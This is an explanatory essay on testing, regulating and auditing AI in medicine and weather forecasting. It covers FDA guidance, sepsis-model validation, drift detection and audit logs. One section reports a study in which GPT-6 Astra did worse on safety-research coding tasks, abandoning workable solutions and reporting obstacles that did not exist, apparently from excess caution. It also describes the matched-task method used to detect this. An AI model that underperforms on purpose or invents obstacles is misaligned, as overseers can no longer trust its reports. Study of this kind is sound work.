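Few doctors use AI in such a well-tested arrangement. The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* covered 1,692 US physicians early in 2026. The most common use was summarising medical research and standards of care, at 39%, three times the share in 2024. Physicians also used AI to draft discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes (30%), document visits and billing codes (28%) and summarise patients' charts (28%). Only 17% used it to assist with diagnosis.

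The AMA's *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows* gives the survey's best-known figure, that 81% of physicians use AI in their practices. The survey report defines the 81% more loosely, as "awareness or use". It consists of 72% who had adopted at least one of the listed uses and 9% who were unsure which ones their practice offered. The press release compares the 81% with 38% in 2023, but the 2023 survey did not offer the "unsure" answer, so 72% is the fairer comparison, and it is still almost double the 2023 figure. The AMA also lengthened its list of uses and began counting partly completed questionnaires, so the exact size of the rise is uncertain, though there is little doubt that use rose.

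Physicians' training in AI has not kept up with their use of it. In the same survey, 27% had received no training from any source, and only 11% of those with some training had received a lot. Most were also at least mildly concerned about losing skills. When asked what would make them more willing to adopt a tool, 88% said it was important that a trusted body had validated its safety and effectiveness and kept monitoring it. The law does not require such a body for many of the text tools they already use.

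### The American line between devices and decision support

In 2016 the US Congress excluded some decision support software from the legal definition of a medical device, so the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does not regulate it as one. The FDA explains how it interprets that law in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). The current version is dated 29 January 2026 and replaced one issued three weeks earlier. The guidance is not binding, but developers can use it to see which products the agency intends to regulate.

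Software is exempt from regulation as a medical device only if it meets four conditions. It must not analyse medical images or signals, such as a heart trace. It must work with the kind of medical information clinicians ordinarily discuss, such as symptoms, test results and published guidelines. It must support a health professional's decision without directing it. It must also be intended to let that professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

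The Swedish screening software would fail the first condition because it analyses images. A sepsis alarm, such as the one the records company Epic sells to hospitals, mostly uses information in the patient's record and fails for other reasons. The FDA lists such alarms as devices because they give a specific diagnostic output and support an urgent decision. A clinician in a hurry is unlikely to have time to review the basis of a recommendation, and the agency notes that automation bias increases when there is no time to consider other information. Urgency can change the status of otherwise identical software. The FDA does not intend to enforce its device rules against a program that predicts a patient's future risk of heart trouble from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. If the same program predicts the risk for the next 24 hours, it comes under the agency's oversight.

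The guidance does not define how soon a decision has to be made to count as urgent. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) points out that the agency also left this question open in 2022. The FDA has relaxed its approach to software that offers a single recommendation, which would normally count as directing the clinician. It will now not enforce the device rules for such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the other conditions hold. The agency gives examples of this exception but no general test for when only one option is appropriate, so developers have to make that judgment first.

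The condition about independent review matters most for accountability. The FDA says that to meet it, the developer should state who the software is for, which patients it covers and what information it needs, and describe in plain language how it works, what data it is based on and how well it did in validation studies. The software should also display relevant facts about the individual patient and flag missing or unexpected values.

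One of the FDA's examples is software that suggests follow-up options after a mammogram report. The FDA would treat it as a device because the doctor cannot tell which information the software took from the record, whether the training and validation cases were independent and resembled the doctor's own patients, or which variables most influenced the recommendation. It would do so even though the decision is not urgent and the developer trained the software on 100,000 cases from 10 clinical sites and described its purpose, users and patients.

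### How a language model could meet the condition

The guidance mentions AI only as one of several methods that a developer might have to describe, and Covington lists this lack of detail as one of the guidance's gaps. Developers of language models therefore have to work out what independent review would mean for generated text.

Suppose a family doctor asks which drug to add for a patient with high blood pressure and kidney disease. A tool with a good chance of meeting the condition would draw on a fixed library of dated guidelines. It would list the facts it took from the patient's record, warn that the latest potassium result was missing, and offer two or three options, each beside the guideline passage that supports it. The developer would publish the tool's test results, including which patients it was tested on and where it did badly. The doctor could then compare the passage with the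 patient's results and reach a conclusion without knowing how the model generated its text. The FDA's example of acceptable software for kidney failure works similarly, matching facts about the patient to criteria in a guideline, though the agency does not say that a language model does the matching.

This design checks the recommendation without showing how the model works. Its weak point is that the model can quote only genuine passages and still leave out the one that warns against the drug in advanced kidney disease. Under the guidance, recommendations should be based on inputs that do not omit material information, but a doctor cannot detect an omission from the answer alone. The developer would have to test for omissions using cases in which the decisive passage is easy to overlook.

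The condition would be much harder for a general-purpose chatbot to meet. It has no defined patient population, its developer usually discloses little about the training data, and doctors can ask it about a stroke in progress as well as a chronic illness. The mammogram software failed despite far better documentation. But the legal test depends on what the developer intends the product to do, so a company can argue that its chatbot has no medical purpose even if doctors ask it medical questions.

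Because of the same focus on intention, software can meet the condition even if no doctor reviews a recommendation. The FDA suggests that some developers may need to test whether users can follow the material, but it does not ask hospitals to count how often clinicians open the sources. A busy doctor may accept an answer within seconds, even when the screen shows the information needed to review it.

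American policy may soon bring more of these tools to market faster. In November 2026 the federal agency that runs Medicare and Medicaid, the main public health insurance programmes, published a plan for clinical AI. ExecutiveGov's *CMS Unveils Clinical Artificial Intelligence Roadmap* reports that the plan discusses quicker routes for lower-risk decision support and stronger monitoring of products already in use. Doctors also want more information. The AMA's *With AI increasingly part of care, transparency and quality are musts* says that in June the association pledged to promote tools that show physicians, where appropriate, how strong the evidence is and where the data came from.

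### How many deployed tools had passed their safety checks

Where a regulator does not examine a product, the hospital's own checks matter more. England has unusually good figures on whether hospitals do these checks, because the law there requires two written safety assessments for digital tools used in the National Health Service (NHS). The manufacturer must assess the product's risks, and each organisation that deploys it must assess the risks in its own setting. NHS England's *What is digital clinical safety assurance?* tells health organisations that they can ask for the manufacturer's documents and should receive them.

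No central body tracks compliance, so in early 2025 Oskrochi, Roy-Highley and colleagues sent freedom of information requests to 239 NHS organisations for their paper *Digital Health Technology Compliance With Clinical Safety Standards*. Of these, 147 supplied usable figures, covering 9,292 deployments. In the median organisation, 25.6% of tools were fully assured, meaning that both assessments existed.

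The 25.6% covers digital health tools of every kind, though people now quote it in discussions of medical AI. Oskrochi and colleagues did not report AI separately. The figure is also for the typical organisation. Across all deployments, only 17.3% were fully assured and 70.1% had no documented assurance. The lower pooled figure suggests that organisations with many tools had assured a smaller share of them. Thirteen organisations reported that every tool was fully assured, and sixteen reported that none was.

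If an assessment is missing, nobody can later establish what risks the hospital considered. The software is not necessarily dangerous, since some hospitals may have tested it carefully and filed the results badly. But even simple software carries real risks. Oskrochi and colleagues recall a coding error in QRISK2, a risk calculator, after which clinicians had to review seven years' worth of wrongly scored patients. The survey left out general practice and adult social care, where compliance remains unknown, according to EMJ's *Digital Clinical Safety Gaps In NHS*. There is no obvious reason to expect hospitals to assess AI more thoroughly than their other software, though they may do so when a product is new and controversial.

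### Authority that an AI agent has to earn

Missing checks are more serious when software acts by itself. Vaidya (2026) explains in *AMA releases governance framework for agentic AI in healthcare* that AI agents carry out multi-step tasks without supervision, so a wrong decision can harm a patient before any clinician can intervene.

The AMA published its framework for such agents on 13 October 2026. Kallur quotes its central principle in *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework*: "clinical authority should be earned through evidence and maintained through demonstrated performance". Under the voluntary framework, a hospital or practice should establish four things: what clinical function the agent performs; what evidence shows that it can perform that function, and what happens if it fails; what it may do and under whose oversight; and who is accountable for the outcome.

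An AI agent's function might be to renew blood pressure prescriptions for stable adult patients at one clinic. The evidence for it would come from comparing several thousand of its proposed renewals with doctors' decisions, with special attention to patients whom a wrong renewal could seriously harm. It would have the authority to repeat the same dose, but would have to pass the case to a doctor if the last blood test was abnormal. A named manager would watch its error rate and could switch it off. The AMA wants the evidence and the authority reviewed repeatedly, and accepts that the limits may change as the technology changes. An update to the underlying model would be a good reason to return the agent to supervised work until someone has tested it again.

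Evidence that an agent has earned authority is hard to collect. The natural approach is to have the agent work under supervision, with a doctor approving each renewal, until doctors rarely correct it. But a low correction rate can mean either that the agent is good or that the doctors have stopped checking. A clinic could find out which by having doctors decide a sample of cases without seeing the agent's proposals, then comparing their decisions with the agent's. The clinic would also have to decide how many errors to accept, because the principle of earned authority doesn't set a limit.

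Liu and Liu propose two documents that would make such decisions easier to audit. One records what an agent may do and under what conditions, much as a hospital defines the scope of practice of a nurse or a junior doctor. The other sets out the evidence that justifies this authority in that setting, along with the remaining risks. If the conditions no longer hold, the agent loses some or all of its permissions. Liu and Liu have not tested the scheme in practice, and they stress that more autonomy is optional. For many tasks, a clinic may do best to keep requiring the doctor's approval.

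Some doctors want a firmer limit. A resolution put before the AMA (2026) in March proposed model laws to stop AI from replacing physicians in prescribing and managing care, and to prevent "AI providers" from obtaining independent licences. Under the more permissive October framework, an agent with enough supporting evidence could gain authority over some tasks. The framework would assign accountability according to each party's authority, control, knowledge of the risks and ability to prevent harm. If the prescription agent renewed the wrong drug overnight, the patient's doctor might bear little of the blame, having never seen the renewal. Most of the blame would fall on whoever allowed the agent to act alone, and on the developer if it had known of the fault.

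## Testing AI advice before use and against outcomes

People can judge an opaque system by its results, as doctors did with aspirin for decades before anyone could explain how it worked. A tester gives the system cases and compares its outputs with the outcomes, waiting for those if necessary. The cases have to be new to the system, because a model can reproduce its training data almost perfectly and still fail on other cases. They also have to resemble the cases the system will be used for. This is harder to arrange because the cases with the worst consequences, such as record heatwaves, often have the fewest precedents.

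### Measures of performance

Suppose a model's temperature forecasts for four days are wrong by +1, −1, +1 and −5 degrees. Its bias is the average error, here −1, so its forecasts are on average one degree too cold. The root mean square error is the square root of the average squared error. The squared errors are 1, 1, 1 and 25, which average 7, so the root mean square error is about 2.6 degrees. The −5 error accounts for nearly all of this because squaring gives large errors more weight. A model with no bias can still be very inaccurate, since errors of +10 and −10 average to zero.

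Alarms need different measures, including sensitivity (the share of true cases caught) and positive predictive value (the share of alarms that are right). Computer scientists call these recall and precision. Suppose 40 of 1,000 patients develop sepsis, and the software raises an alarm for 120 patients, including 24 of the 40. Its sensitivity is 24 out of 40, or 60%, and its positive predictive value is 24 out of 120, or 20%. The positive predictive value depends on how common the illness is. If only 4 in 1,000 patients had sepsis, and the software still caught 60% of cases and flagged 10% of patients without sepsis, only two or three of about 100 alarms would be right, and the value would drop to roughly 2%.

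A system is calibrated if events happen as often as its probabilities imply. Of 200 patients with a stated risk of 10%, about 20 should fall ill. If 40 do, the system understates the risk, even if it ranks patients perfectly. Medical studies usually report how well a system ranks patients separately, as the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). This is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who develops the illness has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who does not, so 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin and 1 is perfect. Doctors can easily mistake a ranking score for a probability. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, note that a score of 60 from the software they tested did not mean a 60% risk of sepsis.

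### Record-breaking weather

AI weather models now often beat physics-based models on average scores, but record-breaking weather contributes very little to those averages. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) tested the models only on record-breaking events in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*.

They used ERA5, ECMWF's reconstruction of past weather, which had also supplied the AI models' training data. They found the highest and lowest temperature and the strongest wind between 1979 and 2017 for each calendar month in each of 244,450 land cells outside Antarctica. Any value in 2018 or 2020 beyond these counted as a record. In 2020 there were 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. These totals count each place and time separately, so one heatwave can produce records in hundreds of neighbouring cells.

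Zhang and colleagues compared AI models with HRES, ECMWF's single high-resolution physics-based forecast. The AI models were GraphCast, Pangu-Weather, the operational versions of both, and Fuxi, which a team in Shanghai developed. All the AI models are deterministic, so each gives one forecast rather than a range.

GraphCast and Fuxi predicted temperature better than HRES at most lead times across all the weather of 2020, and all three AI models predicted wind better. But HRES had smaller errors for record heat, cold and wind at almost every lead time. The gap was widest in short-range forecasts, which trigger warnings. The results for 2018 showed the same pattern.

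The AI models' errors also grew almost linearly with the margin by which the weather broke the record. The models forecast record heat as too cool and record cold as too warm, as if they had a soft limit near the most extreme value in their training data, and they predicted too few records. HRES tended to underestimate heat and wind slightly when the margin was large, but much less than the AI models did. Zhang and colleagues think the likely reason is that physical equations still hold in conditions nobody has observed, whereas a purely data-driven model essentially interpolates between past weather patterns.

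The AI models tended to err on the same events, perhaps because they had learned from the same data. If three of them agree that a heatwave will not break the record, a forecaster has much weaker evidence than three independent opinions would provide.

### The forecaster's dilemma

Choosing test cases by their outcome can make a good forecast look bad. Suppose a forecaster predicts 30 degrees on ten similar days, and the temperature reaches 28 on five of them and 32 on the other five. The forecasts have no bias, but a newspaper that examines only the hot days will find them two degrees too low every time, and a rival who always predicts 32 will look perfect. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015) notes that if people check forecasts only after a catastrophe, the best strategy is to always predict one. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) adds that the practice also misleads evaluators,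 who may dismiss a calibrated forecast as worthless.

A set of observed records is this kind of selection, so Zhang and colleagues also reported errors over all weather, which would expose a model that habitually exaggerates. They compared precision and recall, which account for false alarms as well as misses. They also repeated the comparison on cases where both HRES and the operational GraphCast had forecast a record, whether or not one occurred. HRES still performed better, although far fewer cases met that last condition.

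### What newer models change

The study included no probabilistic AI models, which produce an ensemble of possible outcomes, so it did not test Google DeepMind's GenCast and WeatherNext 2 or the ensemble version of ECMWF's AIFS. It also did not test two deterministic systems now in operation, AIFS Single and NOAA's AIGFS. In *Traditional models still 'outperform AI' for extreme weather forecasts* (Tandon, 2026), Leonardo Olivetti, a researcher at Uppsala University, called the tested models an "older generation". Zhang and colleagues expected probabilistic models to have similar trouble because these models learn from the same history, but in slides from May 2026 they described their evaluation of such models as still under way.

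*Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, October 2026) compared WeatherNext 2 and the operational GenCast with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on heat over land in 2022. The AI ensembles did better at every lead time tested, including on record heat. Between 39% and 45% of heat records were hotter than every forecast in the physics-based ensemble, compared with 9% to 17% for WeatherNext 2. Records also happened about one and a half times as often as the physics-based ensemble predicted, while the frequency predicted by WeatherNext 2 was almost exactly right.

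Wessel and colleagues argue that the earlier comparison was unfair. A deterministic AI model is trained to minimise squared error, so its best forecast is the average of all possible outcomes, weighted by their probability. If there is a one-in-three chance of 40 degrees and a two-in-three chance of 34, that average is 36, which will not occur and may not break a record. HRES computes one possible outcome, so it can forecast 40. On record days, HRES forecast higher temperatures than the average of ECMWF's physics-based ensemble in more than 80% of cases, which suggests that averaging accounts for a good part of the difference.

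This objection is strong, but I don't think it applies to everything in the April study. Zhang and colleagues shifted the forecasts up and down by various amounts before computing precision and recall. That should undo much of the damping, and HRES still did better. A forecaster who uses a single AI forecast also gets the damped number, whatever the reason for the damping.

The result also depends on the reference data. ERA5 contains 622,799 heat records for 2022 and ECMWF's operational analysis contains 795,818, but only 317,268 appear in both. Wessel and colleagues mainly used the operational analysis, on which the developers had fine-tuned both AI models. When they scored the same forecasts against ERA5, the AI models lost most of their lead and fell behind on some measures. When they used readings from 5,778 weather stations, the AI models led again, but by a smaller margin. About half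 of the station records were hotter than any forecast in the AI ensembles, and 62% to 63% were hotter than any forecast in the physics-based ensemble.

The evidence covers one year and one variable, and does not carry over to every hazard. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) found that WeatherNext 2 gave better probabilities for a cyclone's position than ECMWF's physics-based ensemble in about 90% of 41 storms from 2025. But WeatherNext 2 and GenCast both underestimated peak winds, while the physics-based ensemble stayed closer to the reference. Neither the April study nor the October reply covers extreme rainfall. A weather service therefore needs separate tests for heat, wind and rain, and should check whether the ranking changes with different reference data.

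### Training without the famous storms

A stricter test is to remove extreme events from the training data and see whether the model can still predict them. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues did this in *Can AI weather models predict out of distribution gray swan tropical cyclones*. They trained several versions of the AI model FourCastNet, some without any cyclones of Category 3 to 5, and tested them on Category 5 cyclones from 2018 to 2023. The version trained without strong cyclones from anywhere in the world could not accurately forecast the strongest ones. Its general scores did not reveal this, because all versions predicted ordinary global weather about equally well.

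Splitting the data at random would not have revealed it either, because similar extremes end up in both the training and test sets. *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026) makes this point about a rainfall generator, whose developers instead withheld the 96 most extreme storm windows from training, including Hurricane Harvey.

In *Can AI models reliably forecast extreme weather events?*, Nath and Palmer (2026) called for more rigorous testing before public agencies adopt AI models widely. For part of this testing, Nath (2026) proposes in *More extreme weather is coming* that developers leave an agreed set of "iconic" extremes out of training and use them only for testing. Candidates include the Great Storm of 1987 in southern England and Hurricane Sandy in 2012. An event would qualify if it broke a record or was highly unusual, regardless of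 how well it was forecast.

Withholding these storms from training may make the model worse at forecasting the next one, because they are among the best examples it could learn from. A developer could train one copy without them for the test and another with them for use, but the copy in use would then not be quite the one that passed. Testing only on famous disasters also recreates the forecaster's dilemma, so the test would need to include quiet days on which a false alarm counts against the model.

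On 17 June, about six months after the AI models went into operation, the National Weather Service's *Service Change Notice 26-60* (2026) announced NOAA's public pages of running scores. The pages cover AIGFS and the ensembles. They plot performance against both observations and gridded analyses, so users can see whether a model's lead depends on which reference is used.

### Epic's sepsis model and its replacement

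Hospitals have no such public scoreboard, and a poor model can spread widely before anyone outside the developer tests it. Epic released its first sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. In 2021, Wong, Otles and colleagues published an external validation, a test on patients from outside the developer's data, and found that the model missed 67% of sepsis cases. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that the model's AUROC varied from place to place, from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83.

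One possible reason is that the model used antibiotic orders as a predictor. A doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, so an alarm that depends on the order comes too late to help much.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, built on a different method and adjustable to each hospital's records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems. The second version beat the first on every measure at every site. Yet in August 2025, Epic counted more than 100 organisations still using the first version and 95 using the second.

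To compare the sites, Wong and colleagues set the alarm threshold at each one so that the model caught 60% of cases.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score needed to catch 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Positive predictive value | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out for lack of an early blood count | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |

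The second row is the best argument for local validation. If Michigan had copied MetroHealth's threshold of 35, Michigan's alarm would have caught fewer than 60% of cases, possibly far fewer, and nothing on the screen would have shown that it was missing the rest.

The last row depends on which patients are counted. Epic advises against using scores from the first hour if the patient has no blood count yet, so Wong and colleagues excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour without one. At Michigan, 60% of the remaining cases is only about 42% of all sepsis cases. Doctors may well have spotted many of the excluded patients unaided, since they were ill on arrival, but a hospital would be wrong to read "60%" as the share of all sepsis cases caught.

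The result also depends on whether alarms are counted by patient or by individual score. Between one in eight and one in four alarms was right when counted by patient. Staff would have to assess 21 to 35 alerts to find one case if each score were counted separately and sepsis had to follow within 12 hours. Both figures are correct, but the second is closer to what a nurse answering the alerts will experience.

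### Testing on the hospital's own patients

Local validation works best before clinicians see any output. At Mass General Brigham, a group of nine hospitals in the Boston area, Dutta and colleagues trained the second version of Epic's model on about 250,000 of the group's past encounters. They then ran it for nearly six months in 2024, scoring every adult patient every 15 minutes without showing the results to doctors or nurses. The model therefore could not have influenced anyone's treatment in the 198,494 new encounters used to test it.

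The hospitals still had to decide what counts as sepsis. Dutta and colleagues applied three standard definitions and found 5,832, 3,881 and 2,366 cases, with the strictest definition giving the fewest. The AUROC ranged from 0.85 to 0.94 across the definitions, although the patients and scores were the same. A hospital that quotes an accuracy figure should therefore state which definition it used.

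At one threshold, the model caught 82% of cases under the broadest definition, typically 3.4 hours before the patient met the criteria. Staff would have had to assess about nine patients for each true case. The model did better in the emergency department than on the wards, and worst in intensive care, so a hospital could reasonably use it in one department but not another.

### How long a decline can go unnoticed

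To catch drift, a hospital has to repeat its measurements at intervals after launch and decide in advance how large a decline should prompt an investigation. Small declines are hard to distinguish from chance variation.

Suppose a hospital has 100 true cases a month, and its alarm's sensitivity, the share of those cases it catches, falls from 80% to 75%. The standard error, which measures how much a result typically varies by chance, is √(p(1 − p)/n) for a proportion p and n cases. With 80% and 100 cases it is 4 percentage points, so a month at 75% is only 1.25 standard errors below normal, which chance alone would produce fairly often.

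Analysts commonly wait for a difference of two standard errors. Setting 2 × √(0.8 × 0.2/n) equal to 0.05 gives n = 256, or a little over two and a half months of cases. By then the alarm has missed about 13 more patients than it would have before the decline. Even with 256 cases, the measured fall will be smaller than two standard errors about half the time. For an 80% chance of detecting the decline, the hospital needs roughly 540 cases, which takes more than five months. A small hospital with ten cases a month would need over two years to reach 256.

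Large hospitals can check for drift much more often because they have more cases. Mass General Brigham had about 243 cases a week under the broadest definition, so each of its weekly checks, which found no drift, used nearly as much data as the example hospital collects in two and a half months. Smaller hospitals could pool their results, but this might hide a fault that affects only one of them. They can also monitor measures that don't depend on patient outcomes, such as the number of alarms per day or the share of missing blood tests, and investigate if either changes suddenly. Similarly, ECMWF might have noticed its false rain earlier by checking soil moisture values.

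Developers also change their products on purpose. In August 2025 the FDA finalised guidance on predetermined change control plans. According to Becker's Hospital Review, these plans support updates when the developer has planned the modifications, testing and monitoring and the plan has been reviewed. The developer of a sepsis alarm might propose to retrain it every year and release the new version only if it catches at least as many cases as the old one on a fixed set of patients. Once the FDA has accepted the plan, the developer can make those changes without applying again each time.

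Such a plan cannot account for what happens at each hospital. A version that passes the developer's test may do worse on patients in Michigan, and a new laboratory machine can make a model less accurate even if nobody has changed it. Under the framework in Becker's Hospital Review, hospitals should therefore validate the model again after any material change in software, workflow, hardware or patient population.

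### When the alarm changes the evidence

Once an alarm is in use, the treatment it prompts can make correct alarms look false. Suppose it sounds for 100 patients, 20 of whom would develop sepsis without treatment, and early antibiotics prevent 8 of those cases. The records will show only 12 cases, and a model retrained on them could give lower risk scores to future patients like the 8 whose sepsis was prevented.

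The records can also make the alarm look more accurate than it is. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as septic if organ trouble coincided with a suspected infection, which they inferred from orders for cultures and antibiotics. If the alarm leads doctors to place those orders for ten patients whose organs are failing for another reason, the count includes ten extra cases that the alarm appears to have predicted. Both distortions can occur in the same month, and you cannot tell from the totals which is larger.

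Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this may have inflated their results and that the problem has no standard solution. As some reassurance, they report that the rate of recorded sepsis did not change significantly when the new model arrived, and that all four sites had already been using alarms from the old one. They would have preferred to test both models silently, but the hospitals depended on the alarms for patient care. A silent test may be impossible once hospitals depend on a model's alarms, which is a good reason to do it first.

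Another partial remedy is to count only the scores from before the doctors acted. When Dutta and colleagues kept only scores that preceded the first order for a lactic acid test, which doctors often use when they suspect sepsis, the AUROC under the broadest definition fell from 0.89 to 0.75. Cutting off the scores at the first culture or antibiotic order caused no similar drop. Some of the model's apparent ability to predict sepsis therefore probably came from signs that doctors had already noticed. None of these tests measures whether the alarm saves lives. That would require comparing patients treated with and without it, as in the Swedish mammography trial.

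### Matched tasks with different descriptions

A language model can also do the same task worse in one setting than in another. In August 2026, OpenAI's researchers noticed that when they used its GPT-6 Astra model for AI safety research, it was abandoning workable solutions and reporting obstacles that did not exist. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, a Chinese news report on the study that OpenAI published that November, describes how the researchers tested this. They made two versions of each programming task, changing only the names, comments and documentation so that one looked like safety research and the other like work on making AI more capable. They then scored the model's work on both versions against a list of requirements that it could not see.

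Astra completed about 10% of the requirements in the safety version and 16% in the other. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed essentially no difference. Astra's gap was still 5 percentage points when the researchers excluded open refusals, but it almost disappeared when they also excluded every run in which Astra's written reasoning contained even a brief ethical doubt. They found no sign of a deliberate strategy and did not establish the cause, though excessive caution seemed the simplest explanation.

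The study concerned programming and is not evidence that models hold back on medical or legal advice, but its method would be easy to borrow. A hospital could give a model the same patient's details twice, once as an exam question and once inside its own records system, and have doctors mark the answers without knowing which was which. The test should include the hospital's own standing instructions, since a cautious hospital might well tell the model to be careful. In *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, thezvi quotes one of the researchers, Marcus Williams, as reporting that adding such an instruction made Astra's performance gap 50% larger.

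## The record each piece of AI advice should leave

A complaint usually concerns a single case, while tests measure a system's performance across thousands. After the man with the fever collapsed, his family wanted to know about one score from one evening, which they could not learn from any validation study. Answering them requires an audit record, the stored data that show which system produced an output, what input it used, and what the expert did with the output.

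An investigator generally needs to know which version of the AI ran, on what input, what it returned, what the expert saw, what the expert did, and why. The record needs a field for each answer, because people forget and the software may have changed by the time anyone asks. *A global log for medical AI* (Noori, Boussina and colleagues, 2025) proposes a format called MedLog, with nine fields for each use of a medical model, and describes trials of it in hospitals in Switzerland, Vietnam and the United States.

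### One sepsis alert, field by field

The example record below is invented. It uses the nine MedLog fields and adds two, one for what appeared on the screen and one for the doctor's action and reason. MedLog would record this information across its more general fields.

| What the investigator asks | Field | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| Which event is this? | Header | Event 004182, 17 November 2026; data fetched 21:14:02, score computed 21:14:07 |
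| Which version ran? | Model | Sepsis model 2.3, local settings file 11, alarm threshold 35; AI committee approved it for surgical wards on 3 September |
| What started it? | User | Automatic run, every 15 minutes |
| Whom did it concern? | Target | Patient P-5519, two days after bowel surgery |
| On what input? | Inputs | Temperature 38.4 °C (20:50); pulse 112 (21:05); blood pressure 104/61 (21:05); white cell count 14.2 (06:10); lactate, no result |
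| What happened in between? | Internal artifacts | Software replaced the missing lactate with a typical value, 1.4; pulse and temperature raised the score most |
| What did it return? | Output | Score 41, alarm |
| What did the expert see? | Display | "High sepsis risk: 41", with pulse and temperature; nothing about lactate. Nurse N-207 opened it at 21:52, doctor D-031 at 21:57 |
| What did the expert do, and why? | Action and reason | Doctor dismissed it at 21:58: "Fever and fast pulse expected after surgery". Repeat observations in two hours |
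| What happened to the patient? | Outcome | Added 19 November: antibiotics started at 03:40, sepsis confirmed |
| What did users say about it? | Feedback | Added 19 November, doctor D-031: "Show when lactate is missing" |

If the hospital had stored only the score and the dismissal, an inspector would see a doctor who ignored a correct alert. The other fields also show that 38 minutes passed before a nurse got to the alert, that the white cell count was 15 hours old, and that the software had filled in a missing test with a normal value without notifying anyone.

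The times recorded beside the inputs exposed a serious fault in BEACON, a model that the university hospital in Bern was running to warn of failing circulation or breathing in intensive care. In records from patients whose circulation failed within the next eight hours, Noori and colleagues found that the average predicted risk fell from 0.18 to 0.01 as the latest lactate test aged from under 2 hours to over 22. The model had apparently learned to treat a recent test as a sign that doctors were worried, so it rated patients nobody had tested as low risk. Clinicians could not have seen this at the bedside. The model's developers had looked for the effect before launch and found little of it, but they had left out the moments when measurements were missing.

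A hospital also has to keep records when no alarm sounds. BEACON logged an entry for each patient every five minutes, whatever the score. In the Vietnamese trial, which monitored tetanus patients through a sensor, the system created a record only when the predicted probability passed 50%. Such records are enough to study false alarms, but they would be useless to the family of the man with the fever, because his score was too low to create one.

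A weather service could use almost the same fields. For a hurricane forecast, the input field should record the analysis and its version, and the display field should note whether the forecaster saw an adjusted older run. The National Hurricane Center already publishes forecasters' reasons in its discussions, while hospitals have nothing comparable.

### What to add for a language model

A language model's output depends on its whole prompt, including the standing instructions that the hospital or developer adds before what the doctor types, so the record needs to include all of it. The record also needs to include any documents the system retrieved, with their dates; the settings that control the variety and length of answers; and any tools the model used, such as a dose calculator, with their inputs and outputs.

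Suppose the family doctor from earlier asks which drug to add for a patient with high blood pressure and kidney disease, and the answer omits a guideline's warning against the drug it recommends. If the retrieved documents include the warning, the model received it but left it out. If they don't, either the search failed or the library was out of date. The doctor would see the same answer either way, but the fix would be different and might be a different company's responsibility.

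*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes a hypothetical clinic whose software drafts visit notes. Months after launch, the safety office finds a cluster of patients whose abnormal test results nobody followed up in time. To learn whether the drafts contributed, the office needs to know which version and prompt template were active at each visit, when they changed, who approved the wider rollout, and how often doctors accepted a draft almost unedited. In many organisations, this information is scattered across supplier documents, configuration files and emails.

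For this reason they want the log to include human decisions as well as technical events. An approval, or a waiver of a normal safety check, would have its own entry with a named owner, a reason and a limit on its scope. For drafted text, the log should keep the draft and the version the doctor signed. If the two are identical, the draft may have needed no changes, or the doctor may not have read it. The time the doctor spent on it gives some hint of which.

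### How a hash chain exposes alterations

A hospital that expects a lawsuit has a motive to alter its log. A hash chain makes such changes harder to hide. A hash function turns a text of any length into a short string called its fingerprint. The same text always gives the same fingerprint, and changing even a comma gives a completely different one. Each entry in the chain contains the previous entry's fingerprint, and its own fingerprint is computed from the whole entry, including that earlier fingerprint.

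A toy version shows how it works. Write the time of each event as a number, add the previous fingerprint, multiply by 7 and keep the last three digits. Three events from the specimen then look like this:

| Entry | Time | Previous fingerprint | Own fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Alarm sounds | 21:14 | 000 | 798 |
| 2. Nurse opens the alert | 21:52 | 798 | 650 |
| 3. Doctor dismisses it | 21:58 | 650 | 656 |

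For the second entry, 2152 + 798 = 2950, and 2950 × 7 = 20650, which leaves 650.

Now someone changes 21:52 to 21:22 to hide half an hour of the delay. An auditor who recalculates the second fingerprint gets 440, but the log has 650. The forger can replace 650 with 440, but the third entry still contains 650 as its previous fingerprint. The forger can rewrite the third entry too, which makes the chain consistent again, but it then ends in 186 instead of 656. Only someone who recorded 656 at the time, somewhere the forger cannot reach, will notice the change.

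The tool that Ojewale and colleagues built computes a fingerprint of the whole entry with SHA-256, a standard function. In practice nobody can find a second text with the same SHA-256 fingerprint, whereas a forger could match a three-digit fingerprint in minutes. A hospital that controls its own log can still rewrite everything after a given point, or delete the last few entries, and have a valid chain. Replaying the chain therefore can't show that nobody has altered it or cut it short, as their paper claims it does, unless the hospital regularly sends the latest fingerprint to an outside body, such as a timestamping service. The paper offers this as an option.

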